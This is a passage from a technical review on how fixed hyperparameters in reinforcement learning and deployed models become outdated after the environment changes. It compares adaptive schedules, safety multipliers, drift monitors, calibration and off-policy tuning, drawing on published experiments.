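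The reported figures are for a different comparison, in which each method used one group of settings. CSPO returned to safety faster than PPO-Lag in all nine tasks. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to obey a speed limit, CSPO took 2.3 rounds of training on average, compared with 20.7 for PPO-Lag. CSPO also had fewer violations in seven tasks, about as many in one, and more in the remaining one (104 against 83).

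However, CSPO needs a new constant for the strength of its correction. The experiments used 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for robots with speed limits. Setting the constant automatically from the size of the violation controlled costs about as well but didn't consistently improve reward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another automatic update, intended to avoid retuning for each environment. The evidence comes from training in several separate tasks, so it is weaker support for a system whose environment changes during use.

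All these constants are part of the penalty, but exploration can also cause violations, as the cliff calculation showed. After the multiplier changes, the agent still has to learn safer behavior before its violations decrease.

### Violations after the environment changes

The experiments above vary hyperparameters, and some compare several tasks, but they train new agents for each task. A policy that developers freeze before release differs because the multiplier that shaped its weights can no longer respond if costs rise.

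*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested frozen policies in a diabetes simulator, where the agent recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how their bodies respond to insulin and absorb food, and the agent can't observe these differences directly. Eight constrained learning algorithms trained policies on some simulated patients, and the policies were then tested on new ones. The tests covered three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups. Policies that had met their safety constraints in training frequently violated them on the new patients.

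This experiment changes the environment but keeps the penalty's constants fixed. It shows that meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee safety after a shift, but it doesn't show that the old constants caused the failure. A stricter limit during training might have left enough margin for the new patients, or the policies might have failed under any setting because they weren't trained on such patients.

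The researchers added a shield, a program that checks actions before the agent carries them out. It predicts each patient's glucose levels and makes the agent less likely to take actions that lead out of the safe range. With the shield, the time patients spent in the healthy range rose by 13–14% for strong algorithms such as PPO-Lag. The prediction model adapts to each patient, so the shield can respond to a shift without changing the policy.

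The shield also relies on fixed glucose thresholds. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and recommends emergency carbohydrates. At 80 and above, it checks predictions. Between 60 and 80, it leaves the decision to the original policy, because small errors in the readings had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. The medical threshold for low blood sugar is 70, so a patient at 65 already has low blood sugar but depends on the policy whose failure on new patients made the shield necessary. Leaving this gap may be the right compromise for the simulated patients, but patients whose glucose falls faster would drop from 80 to 60 in less time.

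Another way to help a frozen policy is to keep the multiplier active after release. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this with A-Lag. Their policy is a neural network that adapts to a new task by reading its own record of earlier attempts, with no change to its weights. A second part of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the multiplier lowers the probability of costly ones:

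new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost).

The multiplier starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds its cost budget, and falls after one that stays below it. It therefore does nothing to prevent violations during the first episode.

The test tasks differed from the training tasks. In DarkRoom, a grid with hidden obstacles, and in two driving tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, goals and hazards were mostly near the center during training and near the edges during testing. In two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, testing used hidden speed limits that had not appeared in training. The table gives the share of test episodes that went over budget with no multiplier, with a fixed multiplier chosen on training tasks, and with the adaptive multiplier.

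| Environment | Cap | Fixed λ | No multiplier | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 | 13.9% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 | 20.1% | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 | 18.2% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 30 | 10 | 21.0% | 17.4% | 18.4% |

The adaptive multiplier led to a lower violation rate than the fixed one in three environments, the same rate in one and a higher rate in Ant. The reductions are modest, at most 2.3 percentage points, and each figure averages only three training runs.

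Violations can also become less frequent but more severe. In Ant, the adaptive multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess in those episodes rose from about 7 to 12. An operator who tracked only the number of violations would have reported an improvement. A lower average cost doesn't always mean fewer violations either. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost than the same kind of policy trained without A-Lag's additions, but went over budget more often (15.8% against 12.3%).

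When Kwon, Moeini and colleagues tried larger fixed penalty multipliers on the training tasks, violations sometimes increased in PointGoal and CarGoal. This may be because the network predicts only the cost of the next step, so avoiding a small cost now can lead the agent to larger ones later. An engineer who raised the multiplier after the environment changed could therefore increase violations.

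Even the adaptive multiplier relies on constants chosen under earlier conditions. The researchers set each cap on training tasks, using the largest tested value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its reward. This rule limits the loss of reward but doesn't ensure that the penalty is strong enough to enforce the budget. They chose the step size in DarkRoom as a multiple of the cap and used the same multiple everywhere else.

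This experiment comes closest to varying both the hyperparameters and the environment, but it did not include a fixed multiplier chosen on the test tasks. The results therefore can't separate the harm from keeping an old value from the harm that any fixed value would cause. The adaptive multiplier was also larger on average than the fixed one in some environments, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty rather than from adaptation. To measure the harm from outdated tuning, researchers would need to choose one multiplier under the old conditions and another under the new ones, then compare how often and by how much each exceeds the budget under the new conditions.

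## Trials of adaptive against fixed schedules

If no single value suits every condition, a developer can change the value on a fixed schedule or in response to data. The penalty multipliers in the previous section adapted to safety costs, and researchers have also tried adapting exploration and learning rates.

### Decay schedules assume that the world settles down

Most schedules lower exploration and learning rates as training goes on. This makes sense in a fixed environment, because there is less left to discover over time, while each random action still loses as much reward as before. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) states the assumption that "the need for exploration is expected to decrease with increasing training steps". For an agent that is still learning in flight, a fault could raise that need again at any step. *Step-size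 Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learning rate scheduled towards zero eventually makes further adaptation impossible.

The delay this causes is easy to calculate. Suppose that the exploration rate at step t is 100/t and that there are ten actions. Between a change at step s and a later step t, the agent tries any particular unfavored action about

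10 × ln(t/s)

times. In the earlier example of a neglected action that had improved, the agent needed 11 tries to notice. It reaches 11 when t is three times s, so it would notice a change at step 10,000 around step 30,000, and a change at step one million around step three million. With the rate held at 0.01, the wait would be 11,000 steps in both cases. Many timetables stop falling at some minimum, which limits the delay, but that minimum is then a fixed hyperparameter.

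In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) ran standard algorithms in six environments that change during the run, such as one where a car's engine gradually loses power. They took most settings from a public collection of tuned values. DQN failed to adapt, and they suggest that the likely reason was its exploration schedule, which wasn't designed for drift. But their own method, which pulls the value estimates of randomly chosen states back toward a neutral baseline, improved DQN with the same schedule, so outdated estimates were probably part of the problem too.

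### How soft actor-critic adjusts its temperature

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy to maximize reward plus α times entropy, where α is called the temperature. Entropy measures how random the policy is and equals the average of −log(probability of the chosen action). In the first version, α was fixed, and developers had to retune it for each task. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues let developers set a target for the entropy instead.

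At each update, the algorithm draws a batch of past situations from memory and samples actions from the current policy. It estimates the entropy from the probabilities of those actions and then changes the temperature:

α ← α − step size × (entropy − target).

The temperature falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random, which makes the next policy update put more weight on randomness. It works like the Lagrange multiplier on safety costs, except that it responds to too little randomness instead of too much cost.

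Adjusting the temperature to hold entropy constant largely removes the dependence on reward scale. In the earlier two-action example, the agent took the worse action 12% of the time at temperature 1, an entropy of about 0.37, but almost never once rewards grew tenfold. A rule that held entropy at 0.37 would raise the temperature to 10 and restore the old behavior.

The entropy target itself stays fixed. Haarnoja and colleagues set it to minus the number of action dimensions, so it is −6 for HalfCheetah, which has six controlled joints. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions, and a value of −1 per joint is about as random as a uniform choice from 18% of the joint's range. The target does not depend on how dangerous the task is or how fast it changes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the target a hyperparameter, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*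 advises that safety-critical control may need a more conservative target or a separate safety layer.

Haarnoja and colleagues compared automatic temperature adjustment with a fixed temperature tuned separately for each simulated task. The automatic version worked well on all of them, which is good evidence that one rule for setting the target entropy can serve many tasks. It is weaker evidence that the method can handle a change during a run, because the algorithm adjusts the temperature in response to the policy's randomness, not the state of the world. If a neglected action improves, the agent's ratings stay the same, and so do the entropy and the temperature. If a new hazard appears, the algorithm keeps steering the policy towards the old level of randomness.

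### Entropy that follows prediction errors

Wang and colleagues, who derived the square-root rule in *Tracking Drift*, built a method on it called adaptive entropy scheduling (AES). Its purpose is to raise the entropy coefficient when the environment changes and lower it when the environment is stable. Writing λ for this coefficient, they bound the regret at each step by

C₁ × drift/λ + C₂ × λ,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and drift is how far the best policy moves in one step. The first term is the cost of following the change too slowly, and the second is the cost of unnecessary randomness. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

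λ = √(C₁ × drift / C₂).

If drift grows fourfold, the best coefficient doubles, and keeping the old one puts the bound 25% above the new minimum. If drift grows a hundredfold, keeping the old coefficient makes the bound about five times the new minimum.

The derivation makes the learning rate proportional to λ, and the first term actually comes from the learning rate. The derivation also assumes that the learning rate never falls, although AES is meant to lower λ in calm periods. According to the experimental protocol, agents with and without AES shared the same learning rate, so the trials test the schedule more than the theory.

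An agent can't observe drift, so AES uses prediction errors as a signal. A prediction error is the difference between the long-run reward the agent predicted and the reward it received plus its prediction for the next situation. AES takes the 90th percentile of the absolute errors in each batch, smooths it, averages the result over all updates since training began, and sets

λ = κ × √(average error so far).

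The scale factor κ is 1, and λ must stay between 0.0001 and 1, or 0.1 for PPO.

Averaging over the whole run makes λ respond more slowly as training goes on. If the error quadruples after a million updates, the average is only 27% higher 100,000 updates later. λ is then 13% higher, but under the square-root rule it should have doubled. With PPO, λ reaches its upper limit whenever the average error is above 0.01, and is then effectively fixed.

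Prediction errors are also an imperfect guide to when more exploration would help. Noisier rewards increase them even when there is nothing new to find, so AES would add exploration for no benefit. An action that improves after the agent stops trying it produces no errors. If all rewards grow a hundredfold, the errors do too, but λ grows only tenfold. It would have to grow a hundredfold to keep the agent's behavior the same, and SAC's target-entropy rule would make that full correction.

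Wang and colleagues tested AES with four algorithms on 12 tasks: one simple navigation task, five robot tasks in the MuJoCo simulator and six in Isaac Gym. Each task had a version without drift and versions with abrupt, linear, periodic and mixed changes. In MuJoCo, an abrupt change multiplied body mass by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint friction by 0.5 to 1.5. The table gives each result first without AES, then with it. Recovery time is the share of training that an agent needed to regain its earlier performance after abrupt changes, averaged over all 12 tasks. The other columns cover MuJoCo only, with scores relative to SAC without drift. Like SAC, SQL (soft Q-learning) and MEow reward entropy.

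| Algorithm | Recovery time | Score, no drift | Score, abrupt change | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.96% → 7.74% | 1.00 → 1.24 | 0.67 → 0.87 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| PPO | 12.12% → 8.43% | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
| SQL | 15.73% → 9.73% | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.20 |
| MEow | 11.58% → 6.42% | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.67 → 0.95 | 0.27 → 0.03 |

With AES, every algorithm recovered faster on every task. But SAC's MuJoCo score also rose by 24% when the environment did not change. The same 24% gain would have raised SAC's score under abrupt change from 0.67 to 0.83. The score actually rose to 0.87, so about four fifths of the improvement may have had nothing to do with adapting to change. SAC still lost almost the same share of its score to change, and PPO lost a slightly larger share. For SQL and MEow, most of the improvement appeared only under drift.

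SAC is the most informative comparison because its baseline already adjusted its temperature automatically, while the other three baselines used fixed default values. Under the other kinds of drift in MuJoCo, AES reduced SAC's relative loss from 0.32 to 0.24 for periodic drift and from 0.35 to 0.24 for mixed drift, but left it at 0.24 for linear drift.

SAC could recover much faster and still lose nearly as much because recovery ends when the agent returns to its earlier level, while relative loss compares the whole run with one in which nothing changed and the agent kept improving. A run with λ fixed at the average value AES had chosen would show how much of the benefit came from responding to drift and how much from a better average level of exploration.

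### Learning rates that respond to errors

Sutton's incremental delta-bar-delta algorithm (IDBD), from 1992, is the origin of much of the work on adaptive learning rates. It gives each weight its own learning rate and adjusts that rate according to whether successive updates agree. For a single estimate like the drifting average in the mathematical analysis, each new error (the reward minus the estimate) leads to three changes:

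log α ← log α + θ × error × h

estimate ← estimate + α × error

h ← (1 − α) h + α × error.

Here h is a fading record of recent updates, and θ, the meta step size, sets how fast the learning rate α changes. If the new error has the same sign as the recent updates, the estimate is lagging behind and α rises. If the signs keep alternating, the updates are overshooting and α falls. IDBD thus adjusts α automatically using the correlation between successive errors, which could distinguish drift from noise in the earlier example.

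Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a version of that example in which the speed of the drift changed every 50,000 steps. The best learning rate ranged from 0 to about 0.9, and IDBD tracked it accurately. RMSProp, which like Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, moved its step size in the wrong direction, because faster drift produced larger errors, which led to smaller steps when larger ones were needed. In a second problem, where five of 20 weights kept changing, Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than a plain fixed learning rate, while IDBD matched a learner that had the best rates from the start.

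IDBD's main weakness is that its constant θ needs tuning. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the changing weights from 0.1 to 10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best learning rate for the plain method didn't change. Much of this follows from the first update, which multiplies the error by h. Both grow with the size of the weights, so making the weights 100 times larger makes the product 10,000 times larger. θ could therefore need more retuning than the fixed learning rate that IDBD replaces.

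Later methods generalize the idea. *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) found that meta-descent methods are not robust to the shape of the error surface, but that a modified version could adapt faster than common alternatives on changing tasks. *MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) adjusts learning rates to reduce a discounted sum of future errors, and IDBD is a special case of it. It was competitive with the best hand-designed learning-rate schedules on image and language tasks, but those tasks were stationary, and the method still has a fixed meta step size and discount factor.

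More recent results are mixed. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) proposes a learning rate based on the size of the current loss. It matched or beat a constant rate, and its advantage grew as the data became less stationary. But the rule only lets the rate stay level or fall, so the learner can't raise it again after a late change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) suggests that language models trained with reinforcement learning may not need a separate adaptive rate for each weight, because the gradient sizes that Adam adjusts for vary little between weights in that setting.

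Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, start from the intended effect of an update. The designer chooses a fraction η of the current prediction error to remove, and the algorithm works out the step size that should achieve it:

α = η / (squared length of the gradient).

The steps are small where the network's output is very sensitive to its weights and large where it is insensitive. The researchers chose not to decay the learning rate because they regard reinforcement learning as a continual process.

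### An optimizer that pulls back toward its starting point

Muppidi, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Fast TRAC*, present a "parameter-free" optimizer for agents that face a series of tasks. TRAC runs an ordinary optimizer, here Adam, and then moves the weights part of the way back to a reference point, usually the weights the network started with:

new weights = reference + S × (Adam's weights − reference).

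At S = 1 this is plain Adam, and at S = 0 the network is back at its reference point. TRAC sets S from the data by using the gradient at every update to check whether moving further from the reference point or closer to it would lower the loss, and keeping a running total of the results. Nobody knows how much history this total should cover, so TRAC runs six versions, covering from about ten to a million updates, and adds up their outputs.

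The tests used PPO on games and control tasks. The level changed every two million steps in Procgen, and the game changed every four million steps in Atari. In the control tasks, a new constant offset shifted the agent's observations every 200 steps. The table shows some of the total rewards, in units of 100,000.

| Task | Adam | Adam with CReLU | TRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot (Procgen) | 3.4 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
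| Chaser (Procgen) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Fruitbot (Procgen) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Atari, nine-action games | 3.9 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| CartPole | 5.1 | 1.2 | 39.6 |

TRAC did best on all nine benchmarks. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 3,212% over Adam in Procgen, exaggerates the typical benefit because Adam's score in Fruitbot was close to zero. In the other three Procgen games, the improvement was between about 57% and 270%.

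TRAC's advantage over Adam also depends on the kind of change. In CartPole, Adam's performance collapsed after the first change in the observations but held up well when Muppidi and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered gravity by a factor of ten. Testing only changes in gravity would have given little reason to replace Adam. TRAC can also be worse than Adam early in deployment. Starting from weights already trained with Adam improved TRAC's performance in Procgen but reduced it on the control tasks, where TRAC still beat Adam. Deployed systems usually start from trained weights, so the results from trained weights are more relevant to them.

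### Adjusting settings across a population

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, adapts many hyperparameters at once. It trains a group of agents in parallel, each with different settings. At intervals, the worst performers copy the weights and settings of the best, then change the settings slightly at random. This produces a schedule of settings over the run without anyone having to design it.

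In a simulator, this method works like any other tuning, and the resulting schedule suits the simulated world. Using it to adapt after release requires many copies of the real system, and Störck and colleagues note that most deployed industrial systems exist in only one copy. An operator with a thousand similar buildings could do it, but some occupants would have to live with bad settings. Selection at short intervals favors settings that work quickly, as Mesbahi and colleagues' short trials did. The method also has its own constants, including the number of agents, the time between comparisons and the size of the random changes.

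### Whether the new constants matter less

The main objection to adaptive methods is that they have hyperparameters of their own, which also need tuning. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) includes an "Auto" version that adjusts the strength of a penalty, but its designers chose a target of 0.1 for one group of robot tasks and 0.02 for another. The algorithm in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the step size for each weight but still has a base step size and a constant that sets how quickly the influence of old gradients decays.

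Defenders of these methods can reply that the new constants may matter less than the ones they replace. If one value of the new constant works nearly everywhere, an engineer benefits even though there are at least as many constants as before.

The trials support this reply best for changes of scale. In the intentional-update experiments, Sharifnassab and colleagues used one setting for each group of benchmarks. When they removed the automatic rescaling of rewards, their agent's score on a simulated humanoid fell from 6,227 to 5,534, while an earlier method's fell from 4,920 to 1,011. But removing the rescaling of observations cut their agent's score to 718, and on a task called Finger-turn the shared setting was unstable until they reduced it.

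A method that handles scale well may still not adapt to the speed of change. For the drifting average, the gradient is always 1, so the intentional rule reduces to an ordinary learning rate of η. The best value of η still depends on how fast the average drifts.

AES is meant to respond to the speed of change, and its performance seems fairly insensitive to its constants. Wang and colleagues varied the percentile, the smoothing and the limits on λ one at a time, and the average score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, compared with 0.78 for a fixed coefficient. Their sensitivity tables don't include the scale factor κ, which determines how much exploration a given error produces. The form of the rule also mattered. When λ rose in direct proportion to the error signal, the score was 0.76, lower than with the fixed coefficient, although the relative loss from drift was still smaller (0.25 against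 0.31).

TRAC provides the strongest evidence for the reply. Muppidi and colleagues kept default constants that other researchers had recommended for supervised learning, and a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate made a negligible difference. They also compared TRAC with a fixed penalty on distance from the starting weights. The best penalty strength differed between environments and even between successive tasks in the same environment. Every value in a previously recommended range was too small. TRAC performed about as well as the best fixed strength for each environment, which the researchers could find only by running the whole series of changes many times.

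That comparison covered three small control tasks and one kind of disturbance, and it measured only reward. Wang and colleagues also measured only reward, and they switched off random exploration during evaluation. An adaptive rule that caused accidents while exploring could therefore have scored the same as one that caused none.

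## Experiments on detecting the failure and choosing new settings

After the world changes, an operator has to notice that the old settings no longer work and then choose better ones, often before anyone knows which predictions were right. A bank may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repaid, as Solozobov (2026) notes in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. A learning agent gets a reward after each action, but it learns nothing about the actions it didn't take. Its prediction errors can also be a weak signal. In the drifting-average example, a fiftyfold rise in the true error raised the visible error by only 50%.

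### Comparing new data with old

An operator can at least check whether incoming data still resemble the development data. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of doing this on small images altered with noise, rotations and other changes. The best method ran old and new images through an existing classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, and compared the outputs. For each category, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new outputs below each possible value and finds the largest gap. Ten categories require ten tests, so each test has to meet a threshold ten times stricter to keep false alarms rare.

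This method detected 47% of the shifts when given 100 new images and 79% when given 10,000. With 10,000 images, it always detected the strongest noise but detected the weakest only 10% of the time.

Larger samples also make the test detect differences that don't matter. At the usual 5% level, a single test requires a gap of about 0.19 with 100 old and 100 new values, but only 0.019 with 10,000 of each. Rabanser and colleagues found that even the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, differ by this measure, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. When they showed a classifier photographs of familiar objects from new angles, the test detected a change even though the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. Solozobov cites a similar result from deployed supply-chain models, where every test was highly significant but none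 of the differences mattered in practice.

To judge whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. They then checked the original model's answers on the images that the second classifier most confidently classified as new. This check required correct labels, but 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the whole sample would have needed.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* presents D3M, a monitor that uses no labels and is designed to ignore harmless shifts. D3M draws many versions of the model's last layer, all plausible given the training data, and measures how often each version's predictions differ from the deployed model's. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement rate is higher than nearly all those recorded during development. In one test on hospital records, a model trained on data from before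 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. In another, a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 lost accuracy on other age groups, and D3M detected the change.

D3M is less dependable with few cases. On groups of 50 heart patients from other hospitals, it detected the model's deterioration 69% of the time, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, while an older test reached 98%. D3M also has its own temperature, which makes the sampled predictions more varied. The designers have to tune this constant on old data as well, and if they set it too high, the monitor raises an alarm whether or not anything is wrong.

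### Changes that don't show in the inputs

The opposite mistake occurs when the inputs look the same but the right response to them has changed. Solozobov tested this with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years, using four monitors that tracked the applicants' data, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. When Solozobov changed only the relation between applicants and outcomes, all four readings stayed exactly the same in every period, as they had to, because none of the monitors uses the outcomes. The experiment therefore confirms a logical limit of monitoring without outcomes, which *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also states, but it doesn't measure how often such changes occur.

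In the later years of the same data, ordinary drift had already pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum, so the score could not rise when Solozobov added real damage.

The effect of an action can change in a similar way. Suppose engineers rewired a cooling plant so that two commands swapped effects. The sensor readings just before the next command would look normal. A monitor would have to compare each command with its result to detect the swap, and it would still miss the change for commands the controller no longer used.

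Even a monitor that sees the outcomes can miss a shift. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) studied a monitor that checks how typical each outcome is, given its input. When the average input and outcome moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the monitor's evidence of a change grew to more than 10²⁵⁵. When they moved further, to (20, 10), it detected nothing, because the relation between input and outcome was the same as before. The predictions were still valid, but the missed shift could harm an operator who relied on another constant, such as a safety limit chosen when outcomes averaged 0 instead of 10.

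### A temperature that sets confidence

Some alarms rely on the model's confidence, which is often too high or too low in neural networks. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest correction and often the most effective. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax rule turns them into probabilities. This changes the reported confidence but not which category scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose T using held-out data with known answers.

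Suppose a network has two categories and their scores differ by 6. At T = 1, it reports 99.8% confidence. If such answers are right only 95% of the time, T = 2 gives the correct figure. Now suppose conditions change and such answers are right only 82% of the time. The correct T would be 4, but the software still uses T = 2 and keeps reporting 95%. If the operators send only cases below 90% confidence to a person, nobody will review this one.

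Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted T on normal data and then tested classifiers on shifted data. They distorted photographs in 80 ways and randomly replaced some category values in records of advertisement clicks. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Each cell gives the median across shifts, followed by the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the shifts exceeded. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

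| Data | No scaling (T = 1) | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On photographs, the old T still did better than leaving T at 1, though its error grew with the shift and ensembles did better still. On advertisement clicks, the old T did worse than leaving T at 1. The click result is direct evidence against the tuned value, because the comparison changes only T and a different value did better under the new conditions.

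Later work found that the effect of temperature scaling after a shift depends on the model. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) showed that several newer image classifiers are underconfident on normal data. For one of them, ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. But a shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which partly cancels the original underconfidence. A temperature chosen to raise confidence on normal data then makes the model overconfident. At the two highest levels of image distortion, temperature scaling increased the calibration error of another model, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no scaling. Temperature scaling still helped two older models, ResNet and ViT, on two sets of naturally shifted photographs.

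In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), scaling with the old temperature made almost no difference to calibration on cloudy satellite images. One model's calibration error was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it.

An alarm that estimates accuracy from average confidence has the same weakness. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Guillory and colleagues, who found that such estimates get worse under natural shifts. If accuracy falls while confidence stays high, the alarm does not go off.

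### Choosing settings from old logs

An operator who does notice a problem may want to compare new settings without trying them on the real system. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records of an old one. For n records of a situation x, an action a and a reward r, the standard estimate is

value of new policy ≈ (1/n) Σ r × P_new(a | x) / P_old(a | x).

If the new policy would choose an action five times as often as the old one did, each reward from that action counts five times. The estimate is right on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

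*Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (Saito and Nomura, 2024) used this estimate to tune policies in a simulated problem with ten actions. Each policy was trained on 1,000 records and scored on another 1,000. A search program tried 1,000 combinations of settings, which included the type of prediction model and β, the inverse temperature (a higher β means less randomness). The search started from the policy that had produced the logs.

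Tuning greatly improved on the old policy when that policy chose at random. But when the old policy was already close to the best, the search ended with a significantly worse one, even though the estimates, which are all an operator would have seen, showed a substantial improvement.

The same luck that inflates any winning score causes this, but here it can also favor a worse policy. The old policy's own value is easy to estimate because every record counts once. Policies that differ more from it give some records very large weights, so their estimates are noisier. Suppose the old policy is worth 1.0 and 1,000 candidates are each worth 0.8, with independent estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate among the candidates will be about 1.45. Real candidates share the same records, so their errors are not independent and the effect is smaller, but it is in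 the same direction.

A more powerful search can lead to a worse policy. The adaptive program that Saito and Nomura used found higher estimates than random search did, but it also picked overestimated settings more often. When the old policy was nearly optimal, random search ended with the better policy.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that when a predictive model supplies the missing outcomes, the estimate of a policy's performance can be too high even if the policy and the evaluation use entirely separate samples.

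Saito and Nomura's remedy scores each candidate policy by a cautious lower limit on its value and mixes the candidate with the old policy. The old policy's share grows if most candidates do significantly worse than the old policy. The remedy prevented the severe loss when the old policy was nearly optimal, and most of the benefit came from the mixing. It also slowed the search when the old policy was poor.

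The world did not change in these experiments. After a change, old logs describe rewards that no longer apply, so only new records are useful, and a low exploration rate, the setting that needs correcting, makes them uninformative. With ε = 0.01 and ten actions, there is a 37% chance that a particular neglected action is never tried in 1,000 new records, and the estimated value of always taking it is then zero. If it is tried once and earns a reward of 1, the estimate is 1. Two such tries give an estimate of 2, which is more than the action can earn if rewards can't exceed 1.

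### Tuning without labels

In test-time adaptation, a classifier keeps adjusting its weights after release, using unlabeled inputs. Many methods make predictions more confident, on the assumption that confident predictions are more often right. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) asked how an operator could choose the learning rate and other hyperparameters for such methods. They tested seven methods on five image datasets.

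The table shows the accuracy of four of the methods on distorted photographs. Without adaptation, the classifier was right 53.6% of the time. "Consistency" means choosing the setting whose predictions change least under small changes to the images.

| How the operator chooses the setting | TENT | SAR | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident predictions | 5.3% | 11.7% | 63.7% | 61.0% |
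| Consistency | 59.6% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy on a different shifted dataset | 59.6% | 45.7% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy on the original data | 59.9% | 59.5% | 64.4% | 60.7% |
| 100 labeled new images | 59.2% | 59.3% | 64.4% | 60.9% |
| All labels (best possible) | 60.2% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 61.3% |

TENT and SAR train the classifier to be confident, so choosing their settings by confidence rewards the same property twice. The chosen setting can produce a classifier that confidently puts almost every image in one category. An operator who monitored only confidence would think it was working very well.

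The third row is the closest to ordinary tuning, because the operator carries a setting over from another dataset. The carried-over setting worked for three of the four methods but left SAR less accurate than no adaptation. It also became less reliable over time. When Cygert and colleagues ran the same images through TENT ten times in a row, it gave 28.7% accuracy, while the best setting gave 60.4%. MEMO was the least sensitive to the choice of setting because it returns to its original weights after each image, so errors can't build up. However, it is about ten times slower.

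Choosing settings with 100 labels usually gave accuracy within one percentage point of the best choice. At 60% accuracy, the standard error from 100 labels is about five points, which is too large to separate good settings from slightly better ones but small enough to rule out a collapse. Labels can't help if every setting is bad, as with TENT on DomainNet-126, a collection of photographs, drawings and other pictures. TENT's best setting there was 52.2% accurate, compared with 54.7% for no adaptation.

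More recent methods still depend on settings tuned on other data. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tunes on 5% of one held-out dataset and reports that small changes to the chosen values make little difference on related datasets. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a learning rate tuned for long runs on one dataset helped two methods on other datasets, but a third, CoTTA, did better with its default.

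### Failures that leave no trace in the records

A monitor cannot detect a change in the environment that doesn't affect the records it receives. In lending, the change may become detectable later, when loan outcomes arrive. But if an agent has stopped trying an action, an improvement in that action may never be detected, because it affects neither the agent's rewards nor the prediction errors that some adaptive exploration rules use.

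An outdated hyperparameter can also go unnoticed when the operator knows every outcome, because the records don't show what another setting would have achieved. Solozobov describes how some companies reduce this problem by keeping two or three candidate models and sending a fraction of their traffic to the alternatives. A company could test settings the same way, but it would compare only the settings someone thought to include, and only on the outcomes it measures. In the gridworld with the box, such a trial would favor the setting that gets the box stuck, because that route earns slightly more visible reward.

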